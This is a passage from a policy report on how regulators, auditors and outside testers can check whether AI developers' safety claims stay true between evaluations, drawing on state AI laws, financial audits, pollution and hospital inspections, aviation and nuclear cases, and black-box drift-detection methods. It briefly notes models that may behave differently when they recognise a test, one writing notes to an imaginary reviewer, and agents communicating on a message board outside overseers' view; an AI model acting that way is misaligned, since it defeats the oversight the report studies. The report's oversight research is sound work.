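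The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to review them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", so a superficial assessment might satisfy it.

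The audit covers the section of the Act that includes the ban on false statements. If the company claimed that Larch's filter had not changed, an auditor would therefore have grounds to check that claim against the company's records. The incident-reporting rules are in another section, and the Act does not expressly require the audit to check that the developer reported every incident. It also does not require the auditor to test a model.

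If a developer makes a change just after one audit, the next audit could be a year away. Writing the report would take more time, and publishing it could take up to another 30 days. The public and the state would then get a redacted version. The law lets the developer redact the report only for purposes such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, but the state would have to judge the redactions without seeing the full text.

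California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A certifier that kept monitoring Larch might notice the new filter, but only if the developer had volunteered for certification. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could make audits more trustworthy, but developers would not have to commission them. Neither bill became law in 2025, and it is unconfirmed whether either passed before the two-year legislative session closed on 31 August 2026, so evaluators can't yet count on them.

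Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble parts of the Illinois law, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It might still have an indirect legal effect, because a large developer that falsely claimed an auditor had checked its controls on catastrophic risk could break SB 53's ban on false statements.

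### Would penalties make reports more reliable?

The state bans on false statements cover what developers say about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, even when no law required the statement. A large developer could therefore be fined for voluntarily giving an evaluator a materially false report that nothing relevant to safety had changed. Refusing to report would not expose it to a fine unless the law required a report.

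The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million before passing SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar reduction in New York, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

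If each unit in the earlier example of a hidden filter change is $1 million, silence has an expected cost of $1.25 million, against $10 million for admitting the change. A $1 million fine would raise the expected cost of a false clean report only to $1.3 million (a 5% chance of losing $26 million instead of $25 million). The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, which would raise the expected cost to $16.25 million (a 5% chance of losing $325 million), more than the cost of admitting the change. Such a fine could change the developer's decision, but only if the Commission asked the right question and was willing to punish a false answer severely.

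Penalties are less useful when the executive who signs the report does not know about the March filter. The state laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". The executive meets the first condition, but if the company kept no record of filter changes, a court might still find it unreasonable to certify that there had been none. Liability therefore gives the company some reason to keep records. It also gives lawyers a reason to replace "there has been no material change" with "we are not aware of any material change", which is true even if nobody has checked. The AI Act goes further because the Commission can fine providers for negligence as well as intentional breaches.

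A defensible judgement that a change was immaterial is even harder to punish. The two teams at Larch's developer calculated risks of 3 and 4 in 1,000, each below the limit. If the executive relied on both calculations, a regulator would have to show that failing to combine them was unreasonable. This would be much easier to show if the company's framework required it to review changes together, but the laws let the developer decide whether to include such a rule.

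Enforcement also depends on a few public officials hearing about the problem. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their Acts. California's law doesn't expressly bar them, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. California and Illinois protect employees who make some reports to the authorities. Developers must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would help an investigator examine an old statement, but they don't have to record every change to a filter.

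### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by December 2026, almost a year after the law took effect. The California attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face attack, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, but neither of these formal steps establishes that OpenAI broke SB 53. OpenAI also reportedly refused to answer questions from Representatives Ryan and Casar, who had no power to compel a reply on their own.

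New York and Illinois could not yet have punished anyone under their new laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), nine months before it takes effect. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. By December, no fines under those powers had come to light, nor had any published formal request to a frontier developer for information.

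This record contains little evidence of whether developers comply, because the laws are new and incident reports are confidential. From 1 January 2027, California must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If the first report lists no critical safety incidents for 2026, outsiders won't be able to tell whether developers had none, failed to notice them or decided that the events they noticed did not qualify.

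## How well do self-reports and inquiries work in other industries?

Companies in older industries, unlike AI developers, have had to report on themselves for decades. Researchers and official investigators have compared some of those reports with what later proved true. An auditor's quarterly review of a company's accounts most closely resembles an evaluator's questions between evaluations.

### The quarterly review

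Each year, an independent auditor tests the accounts of a company listed on a US stock exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires an accountant to review the company's quarterly accounts before the company files them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees these auditors and sets the procedures for both kinds of check. *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* gives the procedures for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. According to PCAOB, a later version of its standard for quarterly reviews, AS 4105, took effect on 15 December 2025.

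Under the earlier version, the accountant first reads the documentation from the last annual audit and notes any errors and weak controls it found. The accountant then asks managers whether the company's business has changed and whether its internal controls, including policies, procedures and personnel, have changed significantly. The accountant also asks about unusual situations, large transactions in the last several days of the quarter, events since the quarter ended, letters from regulators, and any fraud that managers know of or have heard alleged.

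The accountant also makes some checks that don't depend on the answers, such as reading the minutes of board meetings, confirming that the quarterly figures agree with the accounting records, and comparing the figures with earlier quarters and with what the accountant would expect. If sales had risen 40% while shipments stayed flat, for example, the accountant would ask why.

But the accountant ordinarily has to consider only whether managers' replies are reasonable and consistent with everything else the accountant knows, without corroborating them with other evidence. In a review, the accountant does not test whether controls work or seek confirmation from outsiders such as customers or banks. If something looks wrong, the accountant has to go further, perhaps by reading the contract behind a doubtful sale.

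The accountant can then report being "not aware of any material modifications" that the accounts need. This provides limited assurance, whereas the annual audit aims for reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The review report must also state that a review is substantially less in scope than an audit, so readers know how little testing is behind a clean quarterly report.

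An evaluator who returned to Larch's developer on 1 July could follow much the same steps.

| Quarterly review of accounts | Equivalent for Larch | What the evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Read the last audit and its uncorrected errors | Read the January evaluation and its assumptions | A stated limit for each assumption, such as the filter's miss rate |
| Ask about changes in controls and staff | Ask whether two people still approve every filter edit | Access to the people who do the work |
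| Compare figures with earlier quarters | Compare blocked requests and test scores month by month | Measurements made the same way each month |
| Agree the figures with the accounting records | Match the filter in use with the log of edits | A complete log |
| Read board minutes | Read the safety committee's minutes | Minutes that record small decisions as well as launches |

The questions asked in other industries are easy to put to AI developers, but the records that support the answers are harder to reproduce. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction in at least two accounts, so a false or missing entry often leaves a mismatch. A developer could keep a similar log of its filter edits, but it could not log a change in behaviour that nobody had decided on or noticed, such as Claude Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. If an evaluator had asked Anthropic's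 staff, just before they noticed the habit, what they had changed, a complete and honest answer would not have mentioned it.

Accountants also have a more settled idea of what is material. Under PCAOB's model letter, an error is material if it would probably change or influence the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the information. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and they can add errors together because all are in dollars. The review standard requires accountants to consider errors individually and in aggregate, and warns that small ones can accumulate into a material error in a later period.

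A rule like this would have made Larch's developer look at the February and March changes together, but adding the separate increases of 2 and 3 in 1,000 to January's 1 in 1,000 would have given 6 in 1,000. The true figure was 12 in 1,000, because the effects of the two changes multiply. An evaluator therefore needs to test the combined system, or at least have a model of how its parts interact.

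Frontier AI also differs from other industries in speed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major AI models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so almost every quarterly review would involve a new one. They judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about controls such as logging and access permissions, and then assurance about governance. If they are right, quarterly inquiries would be more useful for detecting a lapsed approval rule than for finding out what a model could now do.

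When a company's controls seem too deficient for a review to be practicable, the scope of the review is restricted, and an accountant who can't complete the necessary procedures has no adequate basis for a report. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a developer that keeps no record of filter changes. Writing "We could not assess this" would tell readers more than a clean report based on a few people's memories.

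### Why auditors don't rely on the signed letter

At the end of a review or an audit, senior managers, normally including the chief executive and the chief financial officer, sign a representation letter. They confirm that they have made all financial records available, have disclosed any fraud they know of, and have no undisclosed side agreements. In a quarterly review, they also confirm that they have disclosed every significant deficiency in internal controls. At the end of the model letter for audits, managers state that "to the best of our knowledge and belief" nothing has happened since the balance-sheet date that would require a change to the accounts.

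Under the PCAOB's standard, AS 2805, these letters are evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's other procedures. The auditor asks for a letter even when other checks have already confirmed its contents. If the company prevents a necessary check on a material matter, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, even if a letter covers that matter.

Under the standard, an auditor may have to rely largely on a company's written statement when there is little other evidence, such as when the company says it plans to close a division. By contrast, when OpenAI answered METR about how it used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max internally, it presumably had records of that use, but METR could not see them. A financial auditor in that position would ask for the records and treat a refusal as a limit on the audit.

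Auditors can also choose who signs. Signatories should know about the matters in the letter "directly or through others", and the auditor can seek separate letters from people with special knowledge, such as whoever keeps the board minutes. At Larch's developer, the head of the filter team and the chief executive would each sign a letter. Current managers must sign for the whole period under audit, even if they joined partway through.

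One variant, the updating letter, closely resembles a clean report on an AI model. In it, managers state whether they have learned anything that would change their earlier representations, and whether later events require a change to the accounts. Auditors use it mainly when a company wants to reuse an old audit report. METR could have asked OpenAI for a similar statement after the November 2025 warning about a possible bug in the checkpoint.

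If managers refuse to sign the required letter, a quarterly review is incomplete. In an annual audit, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion and ordinarily gives no opinion or withdraws. If other evidence contradicts a single statement, the auditor must investigate and consider whether the company's other statements are reliable. By contrast, OpenAI could have left METR's checklist blank and released its model anyway. METR would have published a weaker report, but no rule made the release depend on that report.

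Regulators also criticise auditors who rely too heavily on inquiry. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* cites inspections in which auditors had responded to the risk of fraud only by asking questions. Even full audits often fall short. The PCAOB found significant deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023 (reported in American Accounting Association, 2025). A deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, but the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits could be lower.

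### Did companies report weak controls in time?

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Since 2004, Section 404 of the act has required many listed companies to publish a yearly assessment by their managers of the company's controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The most serious problem managers and auditors can report is a material weakness, which means that the controls might well fail to prevent or detect a material error.

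As with AI incidents, it is hard to measure how often companies report weaknesses in their controls, because nobody has a list of the weaknesses that exist. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that had later corrected their published accounts and could be identified as having had weak controls at the time of the original error. They then checked the control reports issued with the faulty accounts. Since every company in the sample had a weakness, any report of effective controls was wrong.

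Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The other two-thirds had told investors their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years studied, so experience with the law had not made the reports more reliable.

A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu examined a larger group of companies. According to the publisher's summary, the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, it covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. At the time of the correction, 314 of the 525 acknowledged that their controls had been weak all along.

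Of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 134 (30%) had therefore done so in time. This is close to the earlier figure but only partly confirms it, because the two samples probably overlap. Including all 659 companies lowers the share to 20%, but some of the 211 that never admitted a weakness may not have had one.

Rice and Weber also found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital, paid their auditor more for other services or used one of the biggest audit firms. Reporting was more common where the auditor had put in more effort, or where the auditor or the managers had recently changed. These are correlations, but most of them would make sense if companies report less when they have more to lose, and if new auditors and managers notice or admit what their predecessors did not. Most frontier AI developers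 are also large and need a great deal of outside capital.

An honest auditor can also produce a false control report. Using confidential inspection data, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka found in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* that one significant and overlooked cause of these failures was that auditors didn't identify which controls they needed to evaluate. An auditor of Larch's developer could make the same mistake by carefully testing who can copy the model's weights but never checking who can edit the filter.

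Some companies do correct their own reports. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only in an amended control report with 344 others. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers assembled the comparison group for the study.

The 32.4% figure should not be applied directly to AI developers. The sample includes only companies that corrected their accounts, whose controls had failed badly enough to let an error be published. Companies that found a weakness early might have fixed it before it caused an error, and leaving them out makes the reporting rate look lower than it is for weaknesses in general. The sample also leaves out companies with undiscovered errors, which have probably reported fewer of their weaknesses. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not extend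 to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction.

The comparison is still discouraging for AI. These companies had a legal duty to report, a standard definition of a material weakness and, in most cases, an outside auditor who had to agree. AI developers have weaker versions of all three, and faults in an AI model may be harder to find than faults in accounts.

### Candour had a price

The study with Wu examined what happened to companies after they corrected their accounts. If the law had worked as intended, those that had hidden or missed their weaknesses should have fared worse than those that had warned of them. The researchers compared the two groups on SEC enforcement actions, class-action lawsuits, and replacements of top executives and auditors, allowing for how large the error was, how long it lasted, and how the stock market reacted.

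According to the American Accounting Association, an earlier warning of a weakness made SEC action about 6% more likely, class actions 5 to 10% more likely, and the departure of a top executive 15 to 26% more likely. This held even when there was evidence of intentional misreporting. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of claiming ignorance of a weakness after reporting it, which makes the case easier for the SEC or a plaintiff to win.

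Companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems than the researchers could measure, which would explain some of the difference. But the researchers' explanation would apply to AI as well. Suppose Larch's developer discloses in March that its new filter misses more requests, and an attacker gets through in May. Investigators then have a document proving that the company knew. If it had said nothing, they would first have to establish that it knew. A regulator that wants candid reports has to treat a company that disclosed a weakness more leniently than one that concealed it, even after an accident, when public pressure is for harsher treatment.

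### Conduct when nobody is measuring

Control reports concern what a company says between checks. Two other studies measured what organisations did.

Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-particle monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days they were on and days they were off. A six-day cycle moves through every day of the week, so weekday and weekend patterns can't explain any difference between the two.

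The air was about 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The gap was larger when pollution was high and cities had the most reason to fear breaking the federal standard. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents and businesses to cut emissions, on monitored days. This suggests that local officials contributed to the pattern. Even if every monitor reading was accurate, the record as a whole would still have made the air look cleaner than it was.

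Hospitals seem to respond to inspections even when they don't know the date in advance. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined visits to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 by the Joint Commission, the main US body that accredits hospitals. It compared 244,787 Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 admitted in the three weeks before and after. The two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission.

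Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during an inspection died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions (95% confidence interval 1 to 22). At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points. The lower end of the main interval is close to zero, but when the researchers assigned false inspection dates at random 1,000 times, 99.5% of the resulting differences were smaller than the real one. They could not identify what the staff had done differently, since measures such as infections and patient-safety indicators barely changed.

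This could have happened without anyone in the hospitals lying. Staff may be more careful when they know an inspector is on the ward, so the inspector sees better care than patients usually get. Surprise visits don't remove the problem if staff can tell when the visit has begun.

An AI developer has similar opportunities. It could wait until an outside evaluation ended to switch on a cheaper filter, or its engineers could just follow procedures more closely while an evaluator was in the building. A model that recognises a test might also behave differently, even if everyone at the company is honest, a possibility with no equivalent in the air or hospital studies.

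Both studies depended on data that were collected even when inspectors were absent, satellite measurements for Zou and death records for Barnett's team. Outsiders have no such record of a model in internal deployment unless the developer provides it. The average effects were also small, which is some reassurance that conduct doesn't get drastically worse between checks. But an average over thousands of hospitals or monitor sites is little help in estimating the chance of one large change, and a single model with a badly weakened filter could serve millions of people.

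### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to find out whether this arrangement distorted the audit results.

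Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then back-checked some of the plants by repeating the auditor's measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

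Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their emissions. The back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which random measurement errors would not produce. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to see truthful readings and act on them. Better reporting therefore reduced pollution, but this depended on the regulator being willing to enforce the limits.

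The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show which mattered most. An AI regulator that adopted only one might get much less than the full effect. Illinois, for example, will forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but developers there will still hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again will still have some reason to avoid an unfavorable report.

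Brundage and colleagues would go further, with standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to check the auditors. METR already avoids a direct financial tie to developers by refusing payment, but it still needs their permission for access.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI because it requires a pool of auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an established method for sampling a chimney, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Back-checks raise a different problem because a developer may have replaced the model, prompt and filter by the time a second evaluator arrives, whereas staff in Gujarat could return to the same chimney. The developer would have to save the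 exact configuration used in the first test, which is much easier than preserving a factory's emissions.

### The 737 MAX: a change that only some regulators knew about

Aircraft makers must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design is safe, and the FAA lets the maker's own employees do much of the checking. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The original version activated only during unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time.

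In March 2016, Boeing extended its MCAS software to low-speed flight and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. At low speed, a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow could now trigger it. The software kept its name, and its purpose still sounded modest.

*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2020) found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing a change to MCAS, an automated flight-control function. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they were unaware of it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS repeatedly on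 a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. The panel believed the FAA would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if its technical staff had fully understood the system. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, knowledge of the agents' message board was similarly scattered, but inside the company. The MCAS case shows that information can also become scattered inside a regulator. If a developer mentions a filter change to an evaluator's engineers during a test, the people who will write the conclusion may still not know about it.

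In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Better record-keeping would have helped the certification engineers, but it would have been less help against people who were prepared to describe the system falsely.

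The change in MCAS resembles giving an AI agent new permissions without altering the model. In both cases, an existing component gains more power over the system around it, and anyone who reviews only the component's name or original description will miss the change. But an engineer could express the change to MCAS in degrees and calculate its effect on the aircraft. Permission to edit a company's training code has no such scale, so it would be much harder to write a rule that required developers to report changes above a certain size.

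### San Onofre: an honest test with the wrong answer

Unlike AI law, US nuclear rules include a written test for deciding whether a change needs outside approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's operator can alter the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first unless the change affects the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. These criteria include a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident and a departure from the method of analysis used in the plant's safety report. The operator applies the test itself, keeps a written evaluation, and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

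Southern California Edison used this rule when it replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant. Steam generators pass heat from radioactive water inside thin tubes to clean water outside them. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries designed the new ones with a different alloy, a changed internal structure and 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350. Edison asked the NRC to approve some related changes to its licence but concluded that it could replace the generators without prior approval.

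On 31 January 2012, less than a year after one of the reactors had restarted with its new generators, a tube began to leak. Inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating and wearing against each other, and several later failed pressure tests. The leak was small and injured nobody, but Edison never restarted either reactor and retired both in June 2013.

An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam and water would flow around the tubes. The team concluded that Edison had appropriately reviewed the major design changes under the rule, though the team left some questions about methods open. Edison could therefore follow most of the procedure and still approve a dangerous design, because the test relied on a faulty model's prediction.

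The NRC's Office of the Inspector General was more critical in its 2014 report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process to Replace SONGS' Steam Generators*. It found that the agency had missed an opportunity to notice weaknesses in Edison's evaluation during a 2009 inspection, before the new generators went into service. Even after the leak, when the eight criteria had been in force for about a decade, NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison should have sought a licence amendment under them for one of the largest changes a plant can make.

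OpenAI's default for distilled and fine-tuned models has the same weakness as Edison's decision, because it also relies on the company's own prediction. However, the nuclear rule requires a written evaluation even when the company concludes that it needs no approval, so inspectors could later read Edison's reasoning and find the error. If developers had to keep similar records for each change to a model or filter, an evaluator could at least check a sample of their decisions.

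The workload would be far greater for an AI company, which can alter prompts and filters every day, than for a nuclear operator, which may spend years planning one replacement. The company would also need a baseline against which to judge each change. Edison had to compare its new generators with a long safety report that described the existing plant, but many AI developers publish only a system card, which may not mention the exact filter or prompt. San Onofre's operators learned of their mistake because instruments detected radioactivity from a leaking tube, whereas a weakened filter sets off no comparable alarm unless someone keeps testing for that specific failure.

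## Which changes can outsiders detect by testing a released model?

Anyone with an account can keep testing a released model for a weakened filter, or for many other changes, without the developer's help. In a black-box test, the tester sends requests through the API, as a customer would, and studies the model using only those requests and its answers.

The same model can answer the same question differently each time, because it normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Even when the temperature setting, which controls this randomness, is zero, answers can vary a little with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling. A single different answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. To detect a change, a tester sends each of a fixed set of prompts many times, repeats this later, and checks whether the two sets of answers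 differ by more than chance would explain.

The tester also has to choose a false-positive rate, the share of checks on an unchanged model that raise an alarm. At a rate of 5%, hourly checks would raise about 438 false alarms a year (0.05 × 8,760). Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate or a way to combine evidence across checks. A test's power, the share of real changes it detects, rises with the number of samples and the size of the change.

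### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. The study showed how much a product's behaviour could change in three months, though it did not uncover a secret change, because the two versions were openly different.

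However, a model's answers can change without its ability changing. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the fall to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A model that stops writing out its working may do worse at arithmetic even if a different prompt would restore its old score. Safety tests have the same problem. A model that stops answering questions about pathogens may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have started refusing, in which case an attacker with a better prompt could still get the answers.

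### Comparing whole answers

Later methods check whether two samples of text could plausibly have come from the same source, without marking answers right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which each pair of answers to the same prompt has the same token. They add the average count within the first sample to the average within the second, then subtract twice the average between the samples. Suppose 50-token answers agree at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 9 between them. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, whereas an unchanged model would give about zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random piles and see how often the result is at least 6.

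Using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected models that were quantized or carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in their text) with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore not need to guess what a developer has trained a model to do.

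In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Llama's weights are public, and 11 of the endpoints gave answers that did not match them. Each audit cost less than $1. A closed model such as Claude has no public weights, so an outsider normally has to compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested the method independently and found that its power on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than its false-positive rate. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so some of the 11 mismatches may have come from software rather than a change to the model.

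### Watching a single token

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but a tester normally sees only the chosen token. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the leading candidates, which contain much more information. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities. They averaged each candidate token's logarithm over ten requests before a possible change and ten after it, then measured how far the averages had moved.

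Researchers tested token-probability tracking on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They measured success by AUC, roughly the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Token-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Sampling once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

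The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they had tracked for a combined 6.9 years. The true rate for those endpoints could still be as high as about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (at 95% confidence), half the average for the whole sample. The result also covers only conspicuous changes, because the researchers deliberately set a high alarm threshold. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

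*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without token probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and both appear across repeated samples. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method samples five such prompts three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.25^5) of doing so on all five.

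This method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly monitoring costing $2.20 a year. It needs tied prompts, which the researchers found on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model had begun going to an entirely different one. The researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, so these results are weak evidence about how often the leading developers change their own flagship models.

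Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitoring service they run themselves. It sends 800 short requests per round and accumulates evidence across rounds, which avoids the many false alarms that repeated testing can cause. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization in the first round after each change. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

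Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test of companies that resell access to other developers' models. They ask a model 250 times to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models have characteristic favourites, and compare its choices with 5,000 recorded from a trusted source. They studied 16 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They varied the number of requests for four models, and more than 99.5% of decisions based on 250 requests were correct.

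Those trials swapped one whole model for another, which is easier to detect than most of the changes that matter here. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a method for telling two models apart may miss a configuration change to a model that keeps its name.

| Method | What the tester sees | Size of one check | Result in controlled trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
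| Model equality testing | Text | About 250 answers | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Token-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 10 one-token answers | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Tied prompts | First token | 15 answers | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year |
| Accumulated fingerprints | Text | 800 short answers | Four of five kinds of change found at once | Not stated |
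| Choices from short lists | Text, plus a trusted reference | 250 answers | Over 99.5% correct for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

### An alarm is not yet a safety finding

All these methods can detect a change without showing whether it matters. In December 2025 the service run by Leshin and colleagues flagged a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had changed its hardware provider after a machine failed. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between two endpoints' answers with the difference in their scores on a programming test. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the scores.

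The most sensitive methods may also miss the changes that safety evaluators care about most. Larch's February training would probably change its response to the letter "x", but new hardware could trigger much the same alarm. The March filter change would go unnoticed, because both the old and new filters would pass "x" to the same model.

To find a weaker filter, a tester has to send requests that the filter ought to block. A repeated safety benchmark does this with a fixed set of sensitive or harmful prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three announced releases, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, using 141 biology prompts sent five times each. The first two versions were statistically indistinguishable. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the earlier versions had answered, and answered none that they had refused. Random variation should have produced about as many changes in one direction as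 in the other.

Even this clear result does not show that Opus 4.7 was safer, because the additional refusals were on legitimate research questions and the model got no better at detecting harmful ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found, by contrast, that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Testers therefore need to consider refusal rates together with what the model says when it answers.

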